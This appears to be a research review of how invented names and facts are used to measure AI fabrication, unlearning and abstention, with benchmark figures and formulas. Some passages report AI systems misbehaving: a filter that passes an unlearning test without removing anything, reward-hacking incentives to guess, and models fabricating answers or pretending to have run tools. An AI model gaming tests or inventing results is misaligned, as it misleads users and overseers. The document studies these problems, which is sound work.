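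A model that answers the question but cannot complete the sentence has probably learned the depth from texts with different wording. The number must still have come originally from the researcher's page, its only source, but the developer may never have collected that page. The tester should first rule out a simpler explanation, since chatbots often reply to an unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. Explicitly asking the model to fill in the missing number would help.

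A model's failure on both tests is only weak evidence that the page was not in the training data, since the model may have processed the page early in training and forgotten it.

### Forgetting two hundred authors

Invented facts are also useful for studying unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. A company might want to do this when someone asks it to delete their personal information. It is hard to know everything the training data contained about a real person, or what the model would say without that data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing 200 authors.

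GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. In a trial run, it gave most of the authors birthdays in the 1970s, very often in 1975, and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". The researchers therefore specified each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance. They fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 questions and answers, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

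The researchers also fine-tuned reference models on only the fictitious authors to be kept. These show how a model behaves when it was not trained on the others. Outsiders testing a commercial model lack this comparison.

To compare the two, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of the correct answer in new words

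The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the statement that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and an average of 0.1 to statements naming other genres. The ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, which suggests that the model still retains the fact. Rewording the correct answer keeps verbatim memorization from distorting the result. A statistical test then compares the altered model's ratios with those of the reference model. The test's p-value is the score for forgetting, and a high value means the test detected no clear difference between the two models.

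None of the four unlearning methods worked well. When the models had to forget two authors, every p-value stayed below 0.05, so the test still distinguished them from the reference model. With more authors to forget, some models scored well but lost much of their other knowledge. One wrote "running running running" at the end of a sentence answering a question about a writer's future.

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes TOFU as one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks, but research since TOFU's release has found several weaknesses in it. A high p-value on its forgetting test shows only that two models are similar on one measure. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods substantially improved TOFU's forgetting score, yet the altered models gave much lower probabilities to a reference model's answers than other reference models did. One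 method made the model refuse to answer, whereas a model that had never encountered the fictitious author would probably have made something up.

TOFU also uses ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces. Llama 2 scored 0.36 out of 1 before it had been taught anything about the authors, presumably because the answers share words with the questions. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested such measures on 30 models trained on the facts and 30 that were not. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, so it would rank a model that had not learned the facts above one that had in about a fifth of pairs.

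Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that a developer could easily pass the test without removing anything from a model. They wrote a filter that replaced an answer with a refusal if the question or answer contained the full name of an author the model was meant to forget. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions it was supposed to block and none of the others. They also joined a question about an author that altered models had supposedly forgotten to one about an author they should remember. One altered model refused to answer either question, and another answered both correctly.

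TOFU also teaches the facts through fine-tuning, while most of the personal information a company might have to delete would have entered a model during its main training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues used *Hubble* to test that harder case, trying three unlearning methods on biographies the model had processed 256 times. All three weakened the model's memory of the biographies chosen for deletion, but also of similar ones it was supposed to keep.

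## Asking models about things that do not exist

Researchers can measure how often a model makes things up about unplanted entities, such as Lake Ombrieth, from the text of its replies alone, so the test works on any commercial chatbot. They do not have to train a model or publish anything.

Early versions differed mainly in where the questions came from. UnknownBench mixed questions about non-existent concepts with answerable ones, so a model could not score well by refusing every question. HypoTermQA used language models to write questions about hypothetical terms and to check the answers, which made the test easy to extend to new subjects. HalluLens generated new names for each round of testing so that developers could not train on a fixed list. Jung and Gonen object that most such benchmarks cover few subjects or depend on names written by a language model. They built the names in *PHANTOMBENCH*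 mechanically from pieces of real ones.

### Making the names

Jung and Gonen began with 17 collections of real names from medicine, science, law, events, places and creative works. They treated general terms, such as "nuclear chemistry", differently from the names of particular things, which they call entities.

To invent terms, a program splices words together at common prefixes and endings, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with spliced or real words, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To invent entities, the program finds phrases that recur in a category, such as "Battle for" among historical events, and attaches a rarer word from the same category. This method produced "Battle for Wagner" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

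Recombining parts of real names often produces another real name. The researchers searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents and more than 2.6 trillion tokens, for all 109,573 candidates in four styles of capitalisation. They discarded the 31,001 names (28%) that had at least one exact match, more than 5,000 of which occurred over 1,000 times each. After limiting how often any one phrase could recur, they had 62,411 names, made up of 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

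The search can still miss real things, and Dolma has no documents from after 2023, so Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of the names in two more ways. First, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, look up each name with Google Search, and it classified 104 (4.6%) as real. Some of those classifications are probably wrong, because the same model accepted about 7% of the same names without search. Then they asked Gemini for variants with the same meaning and found at least one in Dolma for 156 names (6.9%). That figure is an upper limit, because some of the variants mean something else.

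These errors could matter for a model that rarely accepts an invented name. If 4.6% of the names are real, a model that accepts 3% of them might be accepting only real ones. But when the researchers removed the suspect names and recalculated 64 fabrication rates, none changed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

The invented names also have to be believable, and there is less evidence that they are. Two fluent English speakers rated 110 invented names and 22 rare real ones. They found the two groups about equally plausible, but they hardly agreed on which names were plausible, so the ratings are weak evidence. They also rated the invented names as less specific, at 2.6 out of 5 against 3.6 for the real ones. Some invented names contain clues that would help a well-informed model. For example, "Polish Amarante municipal election" describes a town in Portugal as Polish. Clumsy names probably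 make the test easier. All seven models that the researchers examined for this effect fabricated more when the names were more plausible, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

### Wording the question and judging the reply

The researchers asked four kinds of question about every name: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it happened or emerged, and where. For some terms, they also asked where the word came from, what the thing is used for, and what it resembles.

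They count a reply as fabrication unless it abstains, so the calculation is simple:

fabrication rate = replies that do not abstain ÷ all replies

Deciding what counts as abstaining is harder. A reply counts if the model admits ignorance, suggests that the user has misspelled something, asks for more context, or guesses at a meaning from the parts of the name while making clear that it is guessing. A reply that declines to give a date but implies that the thing exists also counts, so a low rate of made-up dates doesn't prove that the model recognized the name as fictitious.

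Tens of thousands of names, with several questions about each, produced too many replies for people to read, so Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. Given the name, the question and the reply, it classified whether the reply was an abstention. To check the judge, the researchers had four people label 120 replies. They then left out each person in turn and compared how well that person and the judge each agreed with the other three. The judge passed all four comparisons, under a test that makes some allowance for its being cheaper than a person.

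Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, was also one of the 23 models tested. This overlap is less serious than it would be if the judge had to determine the right answer itself. Its instructions state that the term does not exist, so it only has to recognise a reply that treats the term as real.

This scheme does not account for replies in which a model silently replaces an invented name with a real one. A model asked about a "constantflow element", for example, may answer about a constant flow element. The researchers looked for cases where the replacement was very similar to the invented name and occurs in Dolma. Counting all of these as abstentions would lower the overall fabrication rate by only 0.45 points.

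### Asking whether it exists, or assuming that it does

Suppose one user asks a chatbot whether Lake Ombrieth exists and another asks who discovered it. To deny that the lake exists, the chatbot only has to answer "no" to the first user, but it has to contradict the second user's assumption. This difference has a large effect on how chatbots answer.

Jung and Gonen ran the full benchmark on six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. On average the models fabricated in 16% of replies about whether a thing exists, 22% about its date, 29% about its place and 33% about its meaning. Over all four kinds of question, Google's Gemma 3 fabricated in 73% of its replies and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 7%.

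The researchers tested the other models on smaller sets. These are the percentages for some of them on 1,060 invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5 | 54.6 | 32.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
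| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 4% of the terms as real when asked directly whether they existed, but gave a place for 73% of them. It evidently had some basis for rejecting the terms but usually did not use it when the question assumed they existed.

Llama 3.1 fabricated far less often about dates than about existence, so presupposition can't be the whole explanation. Jung and Gonen suggest that the form of the expected answer also matters. A date has to be specific, while a meaning can be almost anything plausible. Similarly open-ended questions, about a term's origin, uses and relatives, also led to more fabrication than questions about dates and places.

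The high fabrication rates for questions about meaning may partly reflect the names themselves. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a person might reasonably explain it as a rash caused by the drug. If a model gives that explanation without a caveat, it counts as fabrication, but it is a much smaller failing than inventing the year the condition was discovered. Questions about a date or place are therefore better for testers who want an unambiguous result.

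### Larger, reasoning and specialised models

Larger models do not always fabricate less. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the rate of fabrication about the location of invented entities fell from 33% in the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, to 16% in the 14-billion-weight model, then rose to 43% in the 32-billion-weight model. Llama with 70 billion weights fabricated meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-weight version, but the two Llama models come from different releases and so differ in more than size.

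Google's newer models did not improve steadily either. When asked what invented entities meant, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated an answer in 32% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 19% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 31%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well on existence questions and badly on the rest. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fabricated meanings for 67% of the invented terms. But Jung and Gonen did not test any model before and after reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

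Their finding that more reasoning reduced fabrication is also less certain than it looks. When they raised GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning, its fabrication rate on questions about where a term came from fell from 73% to 44%. But at medium reasoning, the model answered only a quarter of those questions within the length limit, and the 44% covers only those answers. Had it finished them all, the rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 86%. At high reasoning, it finished so few that the researchers reported no rates.

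Training on a specialist field had mixed effects on fabrication. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, fabricated in 47% of replies about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, fabricated more often than the original, in 76% of replies compared with 67%. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, fabricated in 90% of replies about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

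### What the rates suggest about rare real things

Few people ask about entermolecule chemistry, so the test matters mainly if it predicts how models handle obscure things that do exist. Jung and Gonen compared the invented names with common real names, which occur at least 500 times in Dolma, and with rare ones, which occur at most 15 times. Eight models, two sets of names and four kinds of question gave 64 pairs of abstention rates for each comparison. Abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names, but at only 0.31 with those for common names.

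The models also abstained in similar ways about invented and rare names. The researchers sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling. For the median model, moving 9% of the abstentions about invented names to another type would produce the same mix as for rare names, while matching the mix for common names would require moving 43%.

These results support using invented names to predict when a model will try to answer a question about something obscure. They don't show how often the answer would be right, since a model's description of a rare disease, unlike one of an invented disease, may be accurate. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model abstains equally often on both. It could abstain twice as often on invented names as on rare ones, and the two rates could still rise and fall together across different kinds of question.

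The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so Llama 3.1 may have succeeded partly because it abstains more often in general.

### False statements in replies that abstain

A model can decline a question and still give misleading information. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, which the researchers marked as fabricated. Qwen 3 also doubted the crash, but added that a train derailment near Atlanta airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

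Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and checked their claims on the web. In 23, the model made specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 replies contained false information. That is 17% of the 64, but with so few replies the true share could easily be 10% or 28%. The published fabrication rates count all abstaining replies as successes. Correcting for the false claims would be laborious, because someone would have to look up each claim about Delta's real history.

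### When the model can search

*PHANTOMBENCH* measures what models answer from their weights. Jung and Gonen note that the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now search the web before answering, which often helps them abstain, probably because the search finds nothing under the invented name. Users of these chatbots should therefore encounter less fabrication than the rates above imply. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for factual errors in general, which its recent models make in up to 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without.

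Web search helps less when a real term is so rare that it returns few results, or when the question is in a language with few pages on the subject. Hospitals and security agencies may have to run models without web access, for privacy or safety.

A model given the relevant documents may still fail to detect that a question refers to something absent from them. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from supplied documents and introduced flaws. One kind of flaw was a reference to something the documents rule out, such as a company's non-existent "Mars division". The models had to refuse to answer and identify the flaw. The best of them did so 73% of the time with a single document and 47% with several. These figures are not rates of fabrication, because they combine six kinds of flaw and count a refusal for the wrong reason as a failure.

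### Invented terms in clinical cases

Doctors are more likely to mention a laboratory test in a patient's history while asking a chatbot about something else than to ask whether the test exists, which makes it even easier for a model to accept an invented one. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 physician-checked simulated cases that each contained one invented test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

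The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. The hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82% across models and settings. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect, and short versions of the cases produced slightly more hallucinations than long ones.

A warning helped more, which Mount Sinai's announcement, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, a reduction of a third, although one of the senior researchers says in the announcement that errors were cut nearly in half. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell by more than half, from 53% to 23%.

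*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to under 8%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could usually detect a problem with the invented detail but accepted it unless warned, much as GPT-OSS gave places for terms whose existence it would have denied. The warning may instead have made GPT-5 more likely to reject unfamiliar details in general. Using the same warning on cases that mention only real but rare tests would help distinguish these explanations.

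*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies the 2025 study of six models as not mimicking real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Few doctors would invent a blood test to deceive a chatbot, so the criticism is fair if someone reads 66% as the error rate to expect in a clinic. But a typing or dictation error can also change the name of a real test into one that does not exist. The experiment measures how models respond to such a term in the notes, but not how often one appears there.

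Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study from the same institution, with more than a million prompts to nine models. The researchers inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One summary told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Because milk is real, a model needs medical knowledge to reject that advice, whereas it could reject serum neurostatin simply because it had never encountered the name.

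### Nonsense questions and the strongest models

*PHANTOMBENCH* tests 23 models, including four from the Gemini series but no Claude models or proprietary OpenAI models. The closest evidence about Claude and the OpenAI models comes from tests of nonsensical questions and false premises, which only partly overlap with tests of invented entities.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that use real professional vocabulary but make no sense. Steel.dev's *Specialized agent benchmark* lists 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions were built with 13 techniques, one of which is to invent a plausible framework. Others misapply real mechanisms, so the total score does not measure how often models fabricate answers about things that do not exist.

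Three AI judges grade every reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the top eleven places. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. A May 2026 entry on the project's own page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39.

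As in *PHANTOMBENCH*, reasoning did not fix this. Arena found that it made pushback less common in several families of models, possibly because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive. Claude's rise from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6 suggests that developers can train models to challenge bad questions. It is less clear how much better the newer models are at recognising them. Ashita Orbis, in *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, points out that the grades depend on how a model behaves. A model that identifies a framework as fictitious but tries to help anyway does not receive the top grade.

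Anthropic's own tests are another partial substitute. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's honesty about false premises at 80%, up from 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. CCStartup gives 77% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was released later. These figures do not measure how often the models would describe Lake Ombrieth, because a false premise may concern something real, as when a user asks why a famous person did something they never did.

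Another set of Anthropic's tests is closer to the idea of an invented entity, because the user's request depends on a tool or context that the model does not have. The model can either disclose this or respond as if nothing were missing. Mythos Preview behaved honestly in 85% of cases with a missing tool or capability and 94% of cases with missing context, compared with 90% and 92% for Opus 4.7. Earlier models often fabricated results as though they had run a program or searched a database.

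None of these results covers Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released later, or the strongest models that OpenAI and Google had by late 2026. The rates in *PHANTOMBENCH* don't reliably predict how those models would perform, since even within one family a newer or larger version sometimes did better and sometimes worse.

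## Telling knowledge of limits from general caution

A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a fabrication rate of zero on *PHANTOMBENCH*, but it would be useless. Some of the models that did best on the benchmark may have done so partly by declining more questions in general, since Jung and Gonen found that they also declined more questions about real things. If a model declines to describe Lake Ombrieth, it may have detected that the name is unfamiliar, or it may decline most questions about lakes. One way to find out is to look inside the model for a signal that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

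### Signals of recognition inside a model

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for facts about them. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest.

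A model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few components, called features, chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. They looked for features with a large difference in all four categories.

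They found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the "unknown" feature was active on Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". It was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, while the "known" feature was active less often.

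To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers changed them while the model was processing a question. They added a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the model's internal numbers x:

x(new) = x + αd

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and preventing the model from producing that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. Strengthening the "unknown" feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous player.

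The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The added numbers were also about twice as large as the model's own at that point, so the experiment shows that these features can control refusal, but not how much they control it in ordinary use.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chatbot. The later training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal. A model may also have the signal but make little use of it. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, its answers leaned towards yes, and changing the features had little effect on them.

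The features also influence recall. Model components called attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and some of them retrieve facts associated with a name. These heads drew less on unknown names than on known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them draw less on a known name too.

### How a familiar name leads to a made-up answer

Anthropic's researchers traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in work published in 2025 on the company's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. They tested the model with an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they gave Haiku the start of a sentence to complete, without conversation formatting, it answered pickleball. In a conversation, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

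Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that refusal is the default in this model and that recognising a name can switch it off. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model replied "Basketball".

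The researchers tested this by strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

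This mechanism can fail because a model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it correctly. Haiku recognised the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when the researchers asked it to name one of his papers, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any suppression, it declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher whose name did not activate those features.

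The Karpathy case is a single example, so it is unclear how much fabrication arises this way. But if the explanation is right, wholly unfamiliar names are an easy test. A model could decline every question about Lake Ombrieth because nothing in the name is familiar, and still make up the depth of a real lake whose name appeared a few times in its training data. A model might also mistake an invented name built from familiar parts for a known one, which would fit models' slight tendency to fabricate more about the more plausible names in *PHANTOMBENCH*.

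### Why training rewards a guess

Even a model that could perfectly detect its own ignorance might guess if its training rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its marking scheme might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained fabrications.

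Under such scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right beats declining to answer. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because it may find nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer would earn one point and "I don't know" none. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

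expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 50%, the expected score is −1, so it should decline.

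Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add such penalties to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests could outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

The scoring argument shows what a model that maximised its score would do, but not how much of a real chatbot's fabrication comes from this incentive and how much from a failure to detect its own ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point and describes itself as an experimental complement to the argument. It compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve the facts in both cases, but the honest reply differs between them. The experiment also examines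 the effects of later training and prompt wording, the model's internal state, and whether a superficial cue could explain the results.

A warning made GPT-5 far less likely to accept invented blood tests, even though the warning could not have taught it which tests exist. This is some evidence that ignorance was not the only reason it accepted them.

### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists who ask people what they know have to separate real knowledge from a tendency to claim it. In 2003 Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published the over-claiming technique, a questionnaire that asks people how familiar they are with a list of names, events and terms, some of which do not exist. Someone who claims to know many real items may be well informed or boastful, but claims to know invented ones can't reflect knowledge. Comparing the two kinds of claim gives one score for accuracy and another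 for the tendency to claim familiarity.

A survey about AI used the same idea. Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, reported in October that Harvard's Shorenstein Center had asked more than 5,400 people whether they knew of various AI executives. Among men, 98% said they knew of Elon Musk and 73% said they knew of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. But 53% also claimed to know of Susan Milner and Craig Dalton, whom the researchers had invented. Among women, 40% claimed to know of each invented executive.

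The answers about invented names cast doubt on the answers about real people. Among men, 73% claimed to know of Altman, and 53% claimed to know of Milner, who was invented. If men who had never heard of Altman also claimed to know of him 53% of the time, then the share k who really had heard of him satisfies k + (1 − k) × 0.53 = 0.73, so k is about 43%.

Some of the men Landymore calls bluffers may have been honestly mistaken, because Craig Dalton is an ordinary name and a respondent might easily confuse him with somebody real. The gap between 53% and 40% also doesn't establish that women were better at telling real executives from invented ones, because women may have claimed less about everyone. To tell, one would also need to compare men's and women's answers about Musk and Altman.

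### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates knowledge of limits from general caution. It assumes that every name produces some degree of familiarity, and that a person or model claims to know the name if its familiarity exceeds a cut-off. Real names are more familiar on average than invented ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off.

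Let H be the share of real items that a model claims to know and F the share of invented ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the model does not distinguish real items from invented ones at all. A positive c means a tendency to decline and a negative c a tendency to claim. Here are two imaginary models:

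| | Claims real items (H) | Claims invented items (F) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

B is better than A at telling real items from invented ones, even though it fabricates four times as often about invented items and would rank below A by fabrication rate. If B's developer made it more cautious without changing its sensitivity, so that it claimed only 5% of invented items, as A does, it would still claim 68% of the real ones, compared with A's 40%.

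For the program that always declines, H and F are both zero, so d′ is undefined because z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a claim to each count and one item to each total. With equal numbers of real and invented items, the program then has a d′ of zero, which describes it much more fairly than a perfect score does.

A tester needs many items to estimate these figures precisely. With 100 real and 100 invented items, the difference of 0.73 between the two models' sensitivities would have a margin of error of about 0.65, so B's advantage would be barely distinguishable from chance.

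The choice of real items matters just as much. The men in the Harvard survey had a d′ of about 2.0 when Musk was the real item, but only about 0.5 when it was Altman. Two models' sensitivities are therefore comparable only if the tester gave both models the same items. The formulas also assume that familiarity varies as much among real names as among invented ones, which is doubtful if the real ones range from Lake Superior to a mountain pond.

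A tester can check that assumption by measuring the same model at several levels of caution. The thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose would be convenient for this. The tester could ask the model the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and record H and F each time. A model that can use its own uncertainty should withhold mostly false claims as the threshold rises. If it withholds true and false claims in equal proportion, it has become more cautious without being selective.

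Researchers can also use the AUC, the measure used earlier for copyright traps, to measure how much information a model has about its own errors. The AUC does not depend on a cut-off, so it does not rely on the model's decision to answer or decline. Under the bell-curve assumption, A's d′ corresponds to an AUC of 0.84 and B's to 0.93. In an early, small Gemma chatbot, Ferrando and colleagues found an "uncertainty" feature that distinguished questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it answered wrongly, with an AUC of 0.73. They excluded questions it refused, so the model contained evidence of coming errors but still answered.

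In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on activations from all of a model's layers. When trained on several answers per question, it spotted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.89 across five models. The researchers also used it to decide when the system should abstain. If the detector flagged an answer, the system produced a second one by another method and declined to answer only if that was flagged too. The system abstained far less often this way than when it declined after the first flag. The questions came from existing trivia and reasoning datasets, so the results do not show how well the detector would handle invented entities.

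### Claims about real things can be false too

In the over-claiming technique, testers usually accept people's claims to know real items without checking them. They should ask a model to support such claims, because a model that claims to know a real lake may still make up its depth.

Suppose the test includes 100 real lakes and model B claims to know the depth of 90. The tester then asks it for the depth of all 100, telling it to guess if necessary, and it gets 60 right. If B had claimed to know all 60 of those, it had also claimed to know 30 of the 40 it got wrong. It therefore overclaims on 75% of the real lakes whose depth it doesn't know, but on only 20% of invented ones. B is good at detecting invented names but poor at judging what it knows about real lakes. A mechanism that relies on recognising names, like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could produce this pattern.

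Such a check may also change the interpretation of Model A's 40%. If A knows the depths of only 40 of the lakes and claims to know exactly those, its 40% reflects ignorance rather than excessive caution. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers only from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." It would decline most questions about real lakes, but it would never fabricate and would know its own limits perfectly.

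Researchers therefore need to sort the real items by whether each model can answer questions about them correctly, much as Ferrando and colleagues sorted players and songs. Asking for several facts about each item helps, because a model may get one right by guessing.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that confident fabrication and inappropriate refusal are both forms of miscalibration. In one form, which they call metacognitive, a model misjudges its own competence. Their argument is a good reason to report both errors together. But a model may also guess without misjudging its competence, if its training has taught it that a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth making.

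### Impossible programming requests

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested both errors in computer programming. It included 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some named a software package that did not exist, while others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Another 91 requests served as controls. Each was an impossible request changed slightly so that a program could satisfy it, for example by replacing the invented package with a real one.

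The researchers gave all the requests to 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies, using a note on each request that explained why it was impossible. Its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138, but the researchers settled those labels after re-examining the cases where they had disagreed with Claude, so the figure may overstate its accuracy.

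The models fabricated answers to impossible requests 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the other replies were sensible, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The fabrication rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models refused about 1,400 impossible requests but only one of the 1,547 answerable control requests, so almost all of their refusals were correct.

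This rules out general caution as an explanation for the refusals. Dasu and colleagues conclude that the models refused so rarely because they failed to recognise impossible requests. That may be true of many replies, but the controls do not establish it. A model that can detect a problem but complies unless the evidence is overwhelming would produce the same figures.

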